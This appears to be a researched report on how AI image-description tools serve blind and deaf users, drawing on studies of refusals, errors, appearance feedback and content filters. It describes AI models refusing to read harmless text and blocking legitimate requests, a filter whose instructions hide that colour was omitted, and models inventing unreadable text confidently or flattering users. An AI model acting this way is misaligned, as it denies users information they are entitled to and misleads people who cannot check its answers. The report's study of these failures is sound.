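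The code of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, includes a more informative message for one case: "Appears to contain adult content. No description available." This message gives the reason, and the word "appears" allows for a mistake, so the reader can decide whether to try another tool. If a photograph of an injured soldier failed the safety check, it would presumably get the shorter message, because "adult content" normally refers to sex and nudity.

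Apple's older VoiceOver recognition feature gives a warning and then describes the image. Gobin (2025), in *a Deep dive into VoiceOver settings for iOS and iPadOS*, lists three options for the warning: VoiceOver can speak it, play a sound or do nothing. Sighted people get something similar from Apple's optional Sensitive Content Warning, which, according to Apple, blurs pictures that seem to contain nudity, gore or violence until the user selects "Show". Unlike a refusal, both features let the user decide.

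Apple's newer descriptions may be stricter. A tester of the iOS 27 beta complained that it wouldn't describe sensitive content. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to get detailed descriptions of images and ask questions about them, but not how the software treats nudity or violence.

For medical images, companies rely heavily on disclaimers. Be My Eyes has a warning like Apple's and tells people not to use Be My AI to scan medicines or read dosages. A disclaimer doesn't withhold anything, so a blind person alone with two similar bottles can still ask which is which. But they must then judge how far to trust the answer without being able to read the label.

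### How often a model refused blind users' questions

The best measurement of refusals on blind people's own photographs comes from a two-week diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Between October and December 2024, the researchers gave 20 blind and low-vision people VisionPal, an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed the model only to describe each photograph in one useful sentence, leaving out anything obvious to a blind person. They added no rules about sensitive content, so the refusals came from OpenAI's model or service.

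Participants asked 549 questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photograph. The model openly declined to answer 59 of them (10.8%). It refused 28 of the 156 requests to read text (18%), compared with about 8% of the other questions. Another 15 refusals involved requests to identify people or objects.

Most of the refusals to read text happened because the model treated the content as potentially sensitive. When text was unreadable, the model gave a confident answer instead of declining. Blind readers need the opposite, because they now miss legible text that the model could have read correctly and get false information about text it couldn't read.

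The refusals were also inconsistent. The model transcribed in full a letter about one man's salary payments but wouldn't read similar details from another man's post. It repeatedly refused to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, but answered two other participants' questions about their own appearance. One man got past the filter by accident when his request to describe a man came out as "Discord a man there". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that the content of a request, its phrasing and the composition of the photograph influenced the outcome.

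Be My Eyes advises people to ask a trusted friend or relative about sensitive personal or financial information. If they need help with a letter about pay, the friend learns what they earn. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out that refusals can block information that blind people struggle to get privately in any other way.

The 10.8% figure includes only open refusals. The researchers marked another 35 answers as partly correct because these answers lacked some information but contained nothing false. The model may have withheld details without saying so in some of these answers and simply overlooked them in others, but the categories don't separate the two. The woman who had asked about gender and eye colour wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" rather than no answer on such details.

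All the participants were experienced users of such apps. They knew that researchers would see their photographs, so they may have avoided the most private ones. Even so, 91 of their 551 diary entries contained sensitive material such as faces, medical details or financial documents. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the refusal rate in current apps may be quite different.

### Eighteen models and one instruction

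*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested refusals under more controlled conditions. It gave 18 vision-language models pictures of written text with the same instruction, "Describe the image". The harmful set had 1,200 pictures covering 12 subjects, including violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. Each had a harmless counterpart, so a picture reading "How to make a bomb?" might be paired with one reading "How to make a cake?" The models only had to describe the pictures, not answer the questions in them.

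The table gives results for seven of the models. The last column shows how often a model both warned about harmful text and described the picture. Ren and colleagues also counted some of these responses as refusals, so the last two columns overlap.

| Model | Refused, harmless text | Refused, harmful text | Warned and described, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
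| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 within months of each other, yet one refused 25 times as often as the other. Ren and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on the developer's safety policies and training than on the model's size. Excluding refusals that also described the picture lowers GPT-5's refusal rate to 0.6% and GPT-5 Nano's to 1.6%, but hardly changes GPT-4.1's.

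Most models almost never refused harmless text. The exception in the table was Llama 4 Scout, whose refusals probably didn't come from caution. Ren and colleagues attribute its failures to misreading the text in some places and following it as an instruction in others. GPT-4.1 also sometimes treated the text as an instruction. A model that confuses describing a sentence with obeying it may refuse to read a sign because it wouldn't follow the instruction on it.

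Small changes to the pictures could affect whether a model refused. A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate on harmful text from 70% to 82%, although the words remained readable. Blind people can't check a photograph for blur, glare or clutter before they send it, so they may run into this inconsistency more often than sighted users. An app might refuse one photograph of a dog and describe the next for the same reason.

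Just attaching a picture can make some models more likely to refuse a request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for 1,319 harmless written requests, sent with and without an image. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, refused 40% of them as text alone, 74% with a blank image attached, and 43.5% with filler text added instead. Gemma-3-12B refused 4.5% as text alone, 15.6% with a blank image, and 29.6% with filler text, so the cause may not be specific to images. The requests didn't ask for descriptions, but someone who photographs a thermostat and asks how to make the room warmer is also sending a harmless request with an image attached.

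DUAL-Bench used images of plain black text, not photographs, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. A blind reader therefore can't use its figures to estimate how likely a current app is to refuse the protest photograph, but they show how widely models could differ on a simple request to describe an image.

### Whether to read out harmful text

Ren and colleagues' ideal response is a "safe completion", a term they take from OpenAI, in which the model does the harmless part of a task and warns about the rest. For a picture of harmful text, it would describe the background, font and layout, warn that the text is harmful and withhold the wording. Their scoring was looser. The AI judge accepted any description accompanied by a warning, so a response that quoted the text could have counted as a success.

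Ren and colleagues give several reasons for a model to withhold harmful text that appears in an image. Transcribing the text helps to spread it, though they accept that this is less risky than following the instructions. Some language, such as severe language about child abuse, can cause psychological harm just by appearing in the output. AI companies also have rules against passing on harmful text. But Ren and colleagues recognise that users may have good reasons for wanting to know what an image says, so they offer safe completion as a compromise and leave developers free to choose differently for particular uses. They think a model should still reject a direct request to transcribe harmful text, because that task has no harmless part to complete.

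The test pictures contain only words, which a sighted person can read at a glance. Under this compromise, a blind reader gets only a description of the font and layout, which is almost useless.

Withholding the text also does little to stop it from spreading. Ren and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on the pictures for comparison, with no refusals. Anyone who wants to copy the text can use a program like that. A blind reader can too, provided the model's response mentions that there is text to read.

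The risk also depends on what the text contains. The question "How to make a bomb?" gives no information about making one. A picture of working instructions would be a harder case, because a model could translate them or make a blurred page legible, giving even sighted people information they didn't have. The pictures in DUAL-Bench contained no such detailed instructions.

Psychological harm is a better reason for caution, but it applies to sighted readers too, and Apple shows them a warning and a "Show" button. An app could likewise warn blind readers first, then read the words if they ask. Ren and colleagues give an example of someone with a good reason to know: a person trying to help someone who has expressed thoughts of self-harm in an image. If a blind man's app tells him only that his friend has posted harmful text about self-harm, he can't tell whether she is quoting a song, remembering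 a bad year or writing a suicide note.

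## Errors and missing context that the reader cannot check

If the app reads out a post by the blind man's friend but gets a word wrong, he may be worse off than if it had refused to read the post, because a fluent mistake gives him no reason to ask someone else.

### Four ways a description can mislead

A description can mislead by stating something false, leaving something out, stressing the wrong thing or sounding more certain than it should.

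According to SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), a participant in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey pointed an AI tool at a medicine label and asked how to use the product. The tool's answer was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", but the product was a tube of medicine for the skin.

Omissions are harder to notice. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about errors in such tools. One of them read paper forms with Microsoft's Seeing AI. The app read the words beside a checkbox but didn't mention the checkbox, and it skipped the blank spaces between questions where answers belonged. Everything it read out was on the page, but the user couldn't tell where to write.

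AI-generated descriptions can emphasize the wrong details. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024) give the example of a photograph on a furniture shop's web page selling a sofa. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote one sentence about the sofa and two about the flowers, curtains, rug, lamps and other items. The problem persists. In *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users*, Mirchandani (2026) reports a University of Maryland finding that Be My AI often gives lengthy answers instead of the specific detail a user needs.

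Unwarranted certainty often arises when an app resolves an ambiguity without telling the user. Another of Alharbi and colleagues' participants used Seeing AI to read a work document with the date 10/01. The app announced a deadline of October 1st, but the date was January 10th. If it had read out the digits, the user could have questioned whether the day or the month came first.

Facebook described a photograph of President Kennedy just before his assassination as "Ten people, car". The description contains no obvious falsehood and could pass a word-by-word check against the photograph, but it leaves out the context. A sighted viewer could recognise Kennedy and know what was about to happen, while a blind reader with only those three words might think the photograph showed a family outing.

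### Why the same error costs a blind reader more

A sighted person who reads "chew 4 tablets" can see that the product is a tube and ignore the advice. The blind participant could also tell that the advice was wrong, because a tube doesn't feel like a box of tablets. If the product had been tablets and the error had been in the dose, the participant couldn't have detected it by touch.

Suppose a tool gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, and the user notices a share *d* of those errors before acting on them. The share of answers that mislead the user is then

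*e*(1 − *d*)

When the object is in plain view, *d* is close to 1 for a sighted user, so even a poor tool does little damage. For a blind user, *d* depends on how strange the errors sound. In a hypothetical case, a tool is wrong 30% of the time and the user catches two-thirds of its errors, so 10% of its answers mislead. A tool that is wrong only 12% of the time misleads just as often if its errors are so plausible that the user catches one in six. A lower error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that users are safer.

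*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) cites a study in which blind people caught only about half the errors made by object-detection software. It also cites evidence that blind people find vision-language models' answers more plausible than sighted evaluators do.

Knowledge of the subject raises *d*. One person Dey and colleagues interviewed caught a mistaken measurement because they already knew the field, not because the AI had expressed any doubt. But people mostly ask for a description when they don't know what is in front of them, so they tend to lack the knowledge to check it.

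Dey and colleagues also compare AI with the relatives it replaces. A relative who misreads a label can look again, admit to being unsure, and take responsibility for the mistake later, whereas an AI tool can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one.

### How often the tools are wrong

In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, GPT-4o's first descriptions of blind people's own photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. In the researchers' earlier study, which used an older Microsoft model, the average was 1.96, and only 32% of descriptions matched what a person would say.

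GPT-4o did much worse on follow-up questions, which participants asked in 68% of their diary entries. It answered 22.2% of them incorrectly and declined another 10.8%, so about a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one invented detail. One likely reason it did worse on questions is that a model can stick to what is easy to see when it writes a general description, but may need to identify a small or blurred detail to answer a question.

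The wrong answers included a mistaken address, wrong cooking times and a 100 mg dose confused with 200 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13, up from 2.76 in the earlier study.

Reading tools have long had trouble with small print on curved surfaces. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test of two older tools, Seeing AI and OrCam, which recognised every word on flat printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on surfaces like pill bottles. Poor photographs also lead to errors. The website a11y-paradise summarises a study of AI descriptions of packaged products in which even the GPT model was right only 69.4% of the time when a photograph was blurred, badly framed and rotated. Across the study, blur alone cut the odds of a correct identification by 88%. With a cut that large, a model that was right nine times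 out of ten on sharp pictures would be right only about half the time on blurred ones.

Error rates also differ between users of different languages. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial text recognition is 99% accurate for printed English but less than 75% accurate for printed Arabic. One of their participants tried to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side, and Seeing AI missed the English as well as the Arabic, apparently because of the Arabic text. Another could read nothing in Korean. Average accuracy on English documents would not show these quality-of-service harms.

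Developers have since replaced the models that produced all these figures, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. The photographs won't have improved as much, because a blind person taking one still can't see whether the label is in the frame.

### Errors in captions

Deaf people can often check captions against the speaker's lips and the listeners' reactions, evidence that blind people lack. Many speech recognition errors also produce obvious nonsense. The dangerous errors are those that still make sense, such as a missing "not" or an obscenity that nobody said.

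Hanuschock and Silverman asked caption users what they thought of the quality, but people can report only the errors they noticed. The usual accuracy scores compare captions with what was said, but don't show which mistakes a deaf reader caught. An equivalent of the diary study for captions would have to record real conversations, mark the errors and ask deaf participants which lines they had doubted.

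Sound recognisers alert deaf people to noises such as a doorbell. Alharbi and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people identified false alarms by checking with hearing people they trusted. But if the software misses a knock at the door, the user gets no alert to ask about.

### Medicine, travel and social life

Nearly correct descriptions can be the most dangerous. The study on a11y-paradise includes a description of canned pears as peaches, which could have caused an allergic reaction, and one of agave nectar as maple syrup. A user might smell the mistake if the nectar were described as shampoo, but may not notice it when both products are sweet syrups. Descriptions can also omit details that users need. Chen and colleagues showed participants a description of a medicine that left out its dosage and ingredients, which one participant said were "actually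 what I want".

SmarterArticles quotes another participant who used AI to read inaccessible tax forms and said the errors would have caused "serious tax filing mistakes" if a person hadn't checked the information.

An error can embarrass blind travellers as well as endanger them. Alharbi and colleagues cite a study by Abdolrahmani and others in which blind people tolerated low-risk mistakes from an indoor navigation aid but not a mislabelled toilet door. When the scene is changing, even a correct answer may be out of date by the time the user has heard it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite tests in which live description tools built on GPT-4o handled simple questions about a static scene well but failed when users wanted guidance through a changing one.

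In social life, the harm from a wrong description often depends on who else can see the thing described. A participant in a study by Alharbi and colleagues owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a crowned female dancer from the participant's Cambodian culture. The Seeing AI app described the dancer as an animal. The owner knew this was wrong, but someone who had been given the shirt might have put it away or repeated the description to a Cambodian friend.

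People who post their own photographs have a similar problem, because others can see flaws in the pictures that they cannot. A man who often posts pictures of his guide dog told Chen and colleagues that he worried about whether the pictures were suitable and usually asked ChatGPT to choose the best one. When he compared several models' descriptions of a photograph of a dragonfly, one mentioned that the insect was out of focus. He thought he would have missed this if he had relied on ChatGPT alone.

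### AI as a mirror

Blind people also use these tools to find out how they look. The head of Envision, which makes a description app and smart glasses, was surprised by how many customers used its AI assistant to do their make-up or coordinate their clothes. He said their first question was often about how they looked.

Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, wrote for the BBC about using the app Be My Eyes. According to the summary in *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind*, the app went well beyond describing her. It compared her skin unfavourably with an "almost perfect example" and suggested that a shorter jaw would bring her face closer to what her culture "objectively" considers beautiful. She also interviewed a 20-year-old man who had used AI to choose photographs for a dating profile. The AI's descriptions of his hair colour and expressions didn't match his idea of himself, which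 he said could make a person feel insecure.

According to a reprint of Costabel's article in The Financial Express, at least four apps can, on request, rate a person against traditional standards of beauty and suggest changes to their body. Some users welcome this. One who had lost her sight told Costabel that the AI seemed to be "pretending to be my mirror".

Unlike a mirror, an AI description can rate a face. The rating is an opinion that may reflect the advertising and fashion pictures in the model's training data, and a user who can't see the photograph has no impression of their own to compare it with. Helena Lewis-Smith, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, noted that blind people can now compare themselves both with descriptions of other people and with what the AI presents as a perfect version of themselves. Psychologists fear that this could contribute to anxiety and depression.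 So far the evidence consists of interviews and expert concern, not measurements of users' wellbeing over time.

Flattering feedback can be just as misleading. A reviewer for the American Foundation for the Blind tested a make-up app from Estée Lauder, which reported that her foundation looked great when she had put none on her nose or chin. She had asked a question with a definite answer, and if she had relied on the app's wrong one, she could have gone out with her foundation unfinished.

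A ban on comments about appearance would take away help that people want. Apps would do better to answer factual questions, such as whether someone has lipstick on their teeth, and to offer opinions only on request, labelled as opinions. Costabel could more easily have dismissed her app's comment about her jaw if it had left out the word "objectively".

### How blind people catch errors

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023, 25 of whom were totally blind. All used Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI. The researchers asked each participant for examples of AI results they trusted, doubted and disbelieved, and then discussed how the participant had decided.

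Most participants advised beginners to explore the apps to learn what they do well and badly. Participants often tested the apps in situations where they already knew the answer. One tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant guessed that it had recognised one bottle of tequila, labelled the next one tequila too, and given it a made-up brand. With practice, people also learn to correct routine errors without thinking. For example, they understand "dot corn" at the end of a web address as "dot com", because they know that text-recognition software often mistakes "m" for "rn".

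Users can check some descriptions by touch or sound. An app described one participant's packet as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but the participant could tell by touch that it was corn on the cob. Another participant knew from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one, not a light blue one.

These checks all compare the description with what the user expects, so they can also lead people to reject accurate descriptions that surprise them. A teacher who had never come across a vending machine in a school staff room doubted Be My AI when it described one there. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

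Trying a second app sometimes helps, but it can leave the user with two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. For one participant, one app described an object as a clock and another described it as a hat. Another participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't check with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

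Participants also wanted to tell the developers when an answer was wrong. At present, when one user finds an error, the next may have to find it again.

### Asking again

The DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible publishing, tested the simplest remedy, asking the same service again, and concluded that it had no real benefit. Its *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested* reports that Gemini Flash, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, when given pictures from a science textbook, mostly repeated the same content in slightly different words, whether the testers asked again at once or waited. Gemini's second answer was sometimes more accurate.

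Repetition can even do harm, because a user who hears the same model give the same wrong dose twice may take the second answer as confirmation.

Changing the question is more useful. DAISY's testers gave Gemini a photograph of a toad. It placed the light source on the left when they asked for alt text, but on the right when they asked for a description for a blind person. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with clothes. Gemini said an outfit didn't really match when asked "Do they match?", but called it a fairly standard combination when asked whether the clothes went well together.

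When two answers contradict each other, at least one is unreliable, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Users also have to avoid suggesting the answer, since models tend to agree with the person asking. "What colour is this shirt?" is a better test than "This shirt is blue, isn't it?" If glare or blur hides a detail, users need a new photograph, because rewording the question can't recover what the camera didn't capture.

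### Comparing several models

Chen and colleagues built a system that automates trying several apps. It had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe the same picture three times. Another model then split the nine descriptions into single facts and grouped those about the same thing. The user received a summary of where the models' descriptions matched, where they conflicted and which details came from only one model, and a longer combined description. For one picture, the system described a table as "marble or glass or wood".

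Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the system on nine pictures that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult. Some were blurred, some contained maps or graphs, and some called for an opinion. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable in the descriptions. Each person saw three pictures with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the combined version, so each format had 45 trials.

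| Result | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements correctly identified | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculation correctly identified | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average number of claims questioned per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants questioned 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. They also raised more false alarms, but these made up a smaller share of their factual objections, 13% instead of 22%. In one false alarm, a participant thought Romania was an error because only some of the models had mentioned it when describing a map, but those models were right.

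Part of the improvement comes from the design of the test, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. Chen and colleagues reported how many errors people caught but not how many they missed, so the results don't give a value for *d*. Participants' lower trust suited these difficult pictures, but the study doesn't show whether they would also become too suspicious of descriptions of easy ones. Even so, seven false statements caught in 45 trials is a poor result for people who use these tools regularly, and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing several versions.

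Comparing descriptions from several models does not reveal a mistake that all of them make. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which all three models agreed. But the four models that called every firefighter male, in pictures where nobody could tell the firefighter's gender, would also have agreed with one another. Comparison also adds little when all the models limit what they describe. GPT-4o refused to describe people, and the other two gave only vague details, such as well-defined eyebrows.

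It also takes time. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the full list too much to take in, because a screen reader user has to remember each description while listening to the next. The combined version is more practical for a medicine label or an insurance letter than for every picture in a group chat.

### Stating uncertainty

Blind users listen for signs of doubt in a description, but a model's wording is a poor guide to its accuracy. One of Chen and colleagues' participants considered a description of a graph about Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it didn't use words like "perhaps", yet the graph was one of the pictures described with the most factual errors. Another participant became suspicious of a description that said a card "appears to be" a baseball card and then named the team without qualification.

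A warning about the whole description isn't much help, because it doesn't identify the doubtful part. On a medicine label, for example, the user needs to know that the product's name is clear and the dose is not. Chen and colleagues' system could attach a percentage to each detail, describing a table as marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%). These percentages are only the shares of nine descriptions that mentioned each material, but a listener could easily mistake 56% for the probability that the table is marble.

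People disagree about whether they want confidence ratings. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed thought ratings would let them quickly discard bad results, while others thought the extra speech would interrupt their work. In Chen and colleagues' study, five participants preferred to hear which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, two preferred words such as "well-supported", and four preferred no indication.

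Dey and colleagues recommend a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, and a spoken notice when an answer has failed or the system's confidence is low. These measures would have helped with the date 10/01, where the ambiguity was easy to detect, but they wouldn't help when the model is confidently wrong, as GPT-4o was when it invented text it couldn't read.

### Giving the model the rest of the page

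Comparing models does little to fix a description that is accurate but emphasizes the wrong details. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel tried to correct the emphasis by giving GPT-4V information from the web page as well as the picture. Their browser extension scores each piece of text on the page for relevance, with 55% of the score for closeness to the picture, 35% for similarity to its content and 10% for layout. GPT-4V then picks out the words that refer to something visible and uses them in its description. For the sofa, the extension described the frame, fabric and cushions, and replaced "velvet-like" with "chenille", the shop's word for the fabric.

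Page text could introduce new errors into a description. A holiday rental's page might mention a basketball hoop that isn't in the photograph, or call the property "jaw-dropping". To test this, the researchers collected 24 pictures from online shops, news sites, social media and blogs. They produced short and long descriptions using the picture alone, the picture with the page's raw code, and their own system. Two researchers who didn't know which method had produced each description then judged all 708 sentences for accuracy, objectivity and relevance.

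The three methods scored about the same, so the added context didn't noticeably increase errors, opinions or irrelevant details. The researchers found no case where the system gave a person the wrong name. But with only 24 pictures, they could have missed a small increase, or a rare error with serious consequences. Some of the page's opinions still appeared in the descriptions. A description of the singer Billie Eilish holding her awards said that their golden gleam symbolised a "brand transformation", an idea from the accompanying post.

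Twelve blind and low-vision people then compared descriptions with and without context. They preferred the ones with context 76% of the time for six pictures the researchers chose, and for 16 of the 24 pictures they chose themselves. Their average plausibility rating was 3.75 out of 5 with context and 3.27 without it.

That increase is a little worrying, because the descriptions had become more believable without becoming measurably more accurate. One participant trusted them more because they repeated details from the web page, but the system had taken the details from that page, so the match was no evidence that they were right. If a shop's page names the wrong fabric, the description may repeat the mistake and seem to confirm it. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel acknowledge that errors drawn from the page may therefore be riskier, even if there are fewer.

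For the Kennedy photograph, the extension could take his name from a nearby caption without needing face recognition. It would probably still leave out the assassination, because it keeps only words for things visible in the picture. The reader would have to learn about the assassination from the article. If someone forwarded the photograph without any text, the description would again be "Ten people, car" or a longer version of it.

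### Details nobody thought to ask about

Follow-up questions can fill a gap only if the user suspects there is one. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Beyond Being Accurate*, a study of blind people who want to design objects for 3D printing. Kim, a blind engineer, first rebuilt computer models of objects in clay from descriptions by 12 sighted people. The researchers turned the most useful kinds of description into scripts. Sighted researchers then acted as an AI assistant and read from the scripts to ten blind and low-vision participants, who also worked in clay.

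The team had checked the scripts, so this imaginary AI never made anything up. Even so, all ten participants found the opening overview overwhelming, and nearly all also wanted more detail. One said it might take three pages to convey what a sighted person gets in 15 seconds.

The worst gaps appeared when the researchers asked participants to request a change to the object. Six of the ten then realised they didn't know whether the model already had features that would affect their request. One decided to add sharp claws to a dragon without knowing whether it had any. Another wanted to ask about writing that the description of a US Supreme Court model hadn't mentioned. Kim and colleagues call this the "use-to-editing gap", meaning that a description can be good enough for understanding an object in general but not for changing it.

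Similarly, the Seeing AI user could follow the questions on the paper form without knowing about the checkboxes, but couldn't fill it in. An app can reduce such gaps by asking what the user wants to do, or by listing an object's parts before describing any of them in detail.

Half the participants checked their understanding by describing a feature in their own words and asking whether they had it right. One asked, for example, whether a tail was attached to the back of the animal. The researchers had to keep to their scripts and couldn't answer directly. A real AI model could, but it might just tell users what they want to hear. Kim and colleagues suggest that a system should offer several descriptions of the same feature unprompted, such as its geometric shape and a familiar object it resembles. If the listener imagines a different shape from each description, they know something is wrong.

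### Asking a person

Someone who can see the original can catch all four kinds of failure, including a missing checkbox that every model overlooked. The participant with the tube of medicine decided to check such answers with a person in future, and many of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed asked trusted friends or relatives when the stakes were high. For small things, they asked whoever was there, and one checked the colour of a shirt with the driver of a transport service for disabled people.

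This remedy depends on someone being available, and on the user being willing to show them something private, such as a bank letter or a rash. Sighted people can also misread things, and on matters of taste they may be no more correct than a model. The main difficulty, as Dey and colleagues point out, is that users have to know in advance which answers will matter. A user who is told that a can contains peaches has little reason to call a volunteer unless they already suspect that it might contain pears.

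A sighted helper doesn't have to check every answer. One man asked his father where to point the camera on a utility bill so that it would capture the amount due but not his account number. Every bill had the same layout, so he could use that spot each time.

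## Who decides what is inappropriate

The man with the utility bill decided for himself what his father would see. Designers of description tools often make such decisions for every user in advance, and some add filters to protect disabled people from answers that might hurt or patronise them. In *Audo-Sight*, a master's thesis from the University of North Texas, Ainary (2025) explains the reasoning behind one of these tools in unusual detail.

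### An assistant that leaves out colour

An Audo-Sight user wears glasses with a small camera and asks questions aloud. Speech recognition software turns each question into text, and a vision-language model answers it using a picture from the camera. The system then edits the answer with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for restricting language model output, and reads the result in a synthetic voice.

The instructions for that final stage forbid any mention of colours, of "the visual appearance or attraction of a person or thing", and of "the blind or any other sensitive information". They also include the line "Do not mention that you did not consider the colors". If a user holds up two shirts and asks which one is blue, the model may neither name the colour nor explain why it hasn't. The instructions also call for "important information like values, if present in the question", which might lead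 a model to name the colour anyway. If it doesn't, the user could get a description of the shirts' other features with no sign that the colour was left out.

Ainary also wrote code to block particular phrases and lists 27 of them. Some are slurs or insults, such as "cripple" and "sightless freak". Others express pity, such as "poor thing" and "such a burden". The list also includes everyday expressions that mention sight, such as "look at that!" and "open your eyes".

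### The argument for "blind-friendly" answers

Ainary starts from a sound premise, that an answer should give blind people information they can use without sight. Someone who can't tell boxes apart by colour gets little help from "Take the blue box" but can use "the box that is next to your laptop". Bradshaw, Riahi Alam and colleagues (2026), who tested a later version of the assistant in a separate paper, *Audo-Sight*, drew similar lessons from the comments of eight legally blind participants. They suggested that the assistant avoid telling people to follow signs, and that it could give positions such as "2 o'clock, 5 feet away".

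Ainary then argues that an answer should leave out colour and appearance unless they serve "a functional purpose". But colour has many purposes, and most of them depend on what the user is about to do. Many legally blind people can see some colour, and those who see none still choose clothes that others will look at and may need to ask a shop assistant for the red box. Stangl and colleagues found that blind people wanted different details of a picture depending on where they came across it, so an assistant that has only the picture can't reliably identify which details are useful.

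Another premise is that phrases such as "as you can see" and "it looks beautiful" assume the listener can see, and so fail to respect how blind people experience the world. Some blind people may well find them irritating. But Bradshaw and colleagues describe their participants' views on phrases such as "I see your point" and "Look under your chair", and on when to describe colours, as "subjective preferences", and suggest that a future version should accommodate them. Four of the eight participants had been blind from birth, but the paper doesn't say whether they felt differently from the others about colour.

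The argument also needs a premise that Ainary never states, that a designer can settle these questions once, for all blind users. Elsewhere the thesis criticises assistive products for taking "a one-size-fits-all approach" and recommends adapting to each person's abilities and interests. But the editing instructions apply to everyone, and they drop the exception for colours that serve a purpose.

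Ainary's own test doesn't support the argument. It compared how often the assistant gave three kinds of "inappropriate" answer with and without the editing stage: directions that relied on colour, admiring remarks that might convey pity, and vague answers. All three were much less common with editing. But the test counted any colour in a direction as a failure, whether or not the user could have used it, so a filter that deletes colours was bound to score well. The thesis leaves studies with blind users to future work, but its test material came from VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photographs and questions with answers written by others. Ainary could at least have checked how many of those questions the edited answers still answered.

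Bradshaw and colleagues had blind participants type questions about prepared photographs of a restaurant and an airport, without knowing whether Audo-Sight or GPT-5 was answering. Participants preferred Audo-Sight overall in 62% of responses and GPT-5 in 15%. This result is little evidence for or against the ban on colours, because participants gave speed as a large part of their reason. The later version also sent only some of its answers through the editing stage, mainly to make them more natural and relevant.

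### The placard and the list

Suppose a blind user of the thesis version points the glasses at the bus protest and asks what is happening. The vision-language model reads the placard correctly. The editing instructions remove the woman's skin tone and grey hair from the description, and may also remove her wheelchair if the model treats disability as "sensitive information". The phrase list then flags the word "cripple". The thesis doesn't show whether the code deletes the word or blocks the whole answer, but in both cases the user doesn't get the sentence the woman wrote.

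A filter meant to protect disabled people from abuse has then removed a disabled woman's complaint about abuse. The same list would also interfere with more routine reading. It includes "handicapped", which appears on some older signs for accessible parking and toilets, so a blind wheelchair user could miss the sign for the toilet they need. It also includes "retard", which on a French departure board means a train is late.

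The list does have a proper use, which is to block rude remarks by the assistant, such as telling a user "you won't be able to do this" or calling them a "poor thing". These remarks don't describe anything in the picture, so blocking them takes nothing from the user that a sighted person would have had. Ainary could have kept this protection by applying the list only to the assistant's own words, not to text it reads aloud.

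Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, interviewed 23 disabled social media users, four of them blind or low-vision, and then showed them designs for similar filters that target ableist comments, meaning comments that demean disabled people. Many doubted that AI could tell an insult from a friend's reclaimed use of "cripple", a historical text or someone quoting abuse they had received, as on the placard.

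One of the designs had AI rewrite a hateful comment in milder words. Most participants reacted badly to it, and one called it "patronizing [and] infantilizing". Several pointed out that everyone else would still see the original. The study concerned comments from other people, which users may have good reason to avoid, whereas users ask for descriptions. If people resent having insults aimed at them softened, they seem unlikely to want an app to soften the signs they have asked it to read.

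### Guessing the user's age

Ainary also designed a public version for places such as museums and shopping centres, where many blind visitors would share one system. This version estimates each speaker's age from vocal features such as pitch and tone. If the estimate is under 18, the question goes to Llama Guard, a small model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe using 13 categories, including violent crime, sexual content, hate, suicide and elections. The system blocks unsafe questions and answers safe ones. Questions from speakers estimated to be 18 or older skip this check.

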